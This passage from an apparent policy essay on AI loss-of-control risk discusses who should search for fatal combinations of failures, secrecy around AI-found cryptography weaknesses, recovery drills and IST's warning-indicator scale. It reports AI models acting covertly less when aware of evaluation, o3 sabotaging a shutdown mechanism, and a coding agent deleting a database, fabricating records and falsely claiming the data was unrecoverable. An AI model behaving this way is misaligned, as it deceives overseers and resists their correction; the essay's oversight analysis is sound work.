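An AI model can also distort the result of its own test, whereas a portfolio of mortgages does not behave differently when a supervisor looks at it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. Even an honest developer could therefore publish a reassuring result that is wrong.

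### Who could see which combinations

Suppose 20 conditions matter. One developer can check six of them, a second another six, and a government the remaining eight. Working separately, they can examine 15, 15 and 28 pairs, or 58 of the 190 possible pairs. Each of the other 132 pairs combines conditions that different organisations check, so nobody will examine it until somebody puts the lists together.

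The simplest arrangement is for each developer to test itself. Its staff know its models and security better than anyone else. They can look for combinations of failures inside the company, such as a misaligned agent and a gap in its monitoring, and stop a dangerous experiment without asking permission. But they cannot tell what help an attacker could also get from a rival's model, or how many engineers would still be available in the country during a war.

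American policy relies heavily on this arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the audits include external ones, and the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. California's SB 53 is already law, but it also leaves developers to assess the risks.

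External auditors could supply some of the missing challenge, depending on who chooses and pays them. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies helped design securities that would earn high ratings. An auditor who helped a developer write its safety case would have much the same conflict of interest.

A government body could set the same breaking point for every developer, as the ECB did for banks. It might ask each company what could leave people unable for three days to switch off its most widely used system. Comparing the answers would show whether several developers depended on the same cloud provider. The body could also add information that only a government has, such as how many engineers the armed forces would call up in a war. It would know much less about a rival state's AI systems.

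The EU has strong powers that such a body could use, at least on paper. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. These powers were due to take effect in August 2026. However, the Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission would have trouble investigating many of the combinations that involve conflict.

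The UK has the opposite problem. AISI's tests of models' hacking ability show that it has the expertise, but the government set it up without legal power over developers, so it has relied on companies to share their models. The PRA can compel banks to search for ways they could fail and could tell them to include AI, but this would reach companies that use AI rather than develop it, and only in one industry.

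*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, chairs a government group on AI called the "SI Force". Clayton has appealed to AI companies to act responsibly, as they promised in the accord. Officials can hold a company to a voluntary promise mainly by embarrassing it. General powers such as export controls might let them stop a company from supplying a model, but Congress did not create those powers to make companies search for their own weaknesses. The closest power to compel a search may be the Treasury's authority to survey terrorism losses, which covers only insurers.

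A joint body could examine several developers and states together. It would be best placed to study a standoff in which each side keeps a suspect AI system running because the other does. It would also be the hardest to create, since each state would have to reveal which of its systems it relies on too heavily to switch off. No treaty appears to give an international body the right to inspect AI developers in several countries.

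Banking offers two models for a joint body. The ECB can impose requirements on large banks across the euro area because governments gave it that power in law. The Basel Committee writes standards that have no legal force until each country adopts them. An AI body would almost certainly have to start like the Basel Committee. Allied governments could exchange lists of dangerous conditions without revealing where each one applies. Rival states might at least agree to test their hotline together.

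A national body looks like the best choice to run a first search. It could combine the developers' lists with the government's own and would need no treaty, though it would need a law, or unusually cooperative companies, to get the developers' lists.

### Keeping the results secret

Publishing a list of fatal combinations would help attackers, but keeping it secret would stop outsiders from correcting its mistakes. In the invented country with four defences, one arrow missing from the fault tree changed which policy was best, and the person who knows about such an arrow may well work outside the organisation that made the list.

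Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice in late 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

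The days before the statement showed that partial disclosure can cause confusion. On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other government offices warned that AI companies had made discoveries that affected some cryptography in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Caputo and his co-authors describe cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the danger was while the price of Bitcoin plunged. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still thought businesses should upgrade quickly. Because the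 methods were secret, outsiders could not directly check how bad the weaknesses were.

The companies could reveal as much as they did partly because a remedy already existed. Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, uses different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. Much like the $700 billion in 2009, it gave people who heard the bad news a way to act on it. If a search found a fatal combination with no remedy, officials would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

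Secrecy mainly buys time, though. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so others may find them too. Suppose five other groups each have a 10% chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds within t years is

1 − 0.9⁵ᵗ.

That is 79% over three years but only 26% over seven months. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now, which is the right response to a secret that may not last. Other organisations will also need to act quickly, and many of them know less about the problem.

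For fatal combinations, a government could publish the breaking point, the method, the number of combinations found and a deadline for dealing with them. It could give the full list to a few outside reviewers with security clearance, who would look for missing causes. After the repairs, it could publish the details. The ECB did something similar when it reported how many banks planned each mitigating action without naming the banks.

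The deadline matters because officials can easily neglect a weakness that nobody else knows about. They could also leave a sealed copy of the list with a court or a parliamentary committee. If a disaster followed, investigators could find out whether the government had known about the combination and what it had done about it.

### Removing shared weaknesses and rehearsing recovery

The response to the cryptography findings also shows that removing a shared weakness begins with finding where it is. The NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. An organisation may not know which methods its older software depends on. A government could similarly list the essential services that rely on the same AI model, cloud provider or team of engineers.

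It could then start with the failures that appear in the largest number of minimal cut sets. If a search finds five fatal combinations and three of them include the failure of one cloud provider, a working backup for that provider would guard against all three. But the replacement must not become another shared weakness. On 30 November, days before the joint statement, Anthropic announced that unreleased AI models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and it is unrelated to the weaknesses in the older methods, but it is still a reason to be able to change methods again quickly.

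Some weaknesses will remain, so people also need to practise recovering from them. If a recovery plan has ten steps and each independently works 95% of the time, the plan works only about 60% of the time. A rehearsal can show which steps fail, and whether the person who must authorise a shutdown can be reached at night. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that IST's two tabletop exercises on AI crises revealed a wide gap in how well people understood the consequences of losing control. Officials who first learn those consequences during a real loss of control will carry out the rest of the plan badly.

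### Watching for warning signs

IST's report also proposes a way to watch for loss of control. The method borrows from the warning systems that American intelligence agencies built during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An "indicator" is a behaviour that people decide in advance to look for, and an "indication" is evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. As one indication of self-preservation, they cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

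The indications feed into a scale:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours, in research or in use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Similar incidents across different uses, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
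| 5 | Controls that no longer work, and large-scale harm that people have few ways to contain |

The researchers take no position on the present level, and their definitions would make it hard to agree on one. The coding system that deleted a company's database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The report counts this as a sign of deception, self-preservation and scheming, so this one case combined three indicators with concealment and real harm. If any one item listed for Level 4 is enough, a single quickly contained accident put the world there, but if every item is necessary, the world could stay below Level 4 through a long series of serious incidents. IST would need to specify which rule applies before anyone tied an emergency response to the scale.

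All seven indicators also describe the behaviour of AI systems. None covers a broken hotline, a shortage of engineers or a criminal group with a new hacking tool, so the scale could stay at Level 2 even as conditions developed that would be fatal in combination with that behaviour. A government would need to track those conditions as well as the scale.

It should also respond to weaker evidence when another condition is already present. Let p be the chance that a suspect AI system is really misaligned. Withdrawing it is worthwhile when

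p × extra damage if it is misaligned > cost of withdrawing it.

In the earlier table of invented damage figures, misalignment alone does $2 billion of damage, but it adds $350 billion to the damage from a conflict. If withdrawal costs $1 billion in peacetime and $20 billion during a conflict, officials should act in peacetime only when p is above 50%, but during a conflict they should act when it is above about 6%. The same warning sign could therefore justify an inspection in peacetime and a shutdown during a conflict.

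Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give too little time. New capabilities could lead to a loss of control by a route nobody has listed, and dangerous systems might be widely used by Level 4. AI systems can also act faster than people can respond, so for the fastest systems the first response would have to be automatic, such as cutting off network access until an engineer has investigated. But an automatic cut-off could disable a country's cyber defences during a standoff, so officials need to decide in peacetime which systems it should cover.
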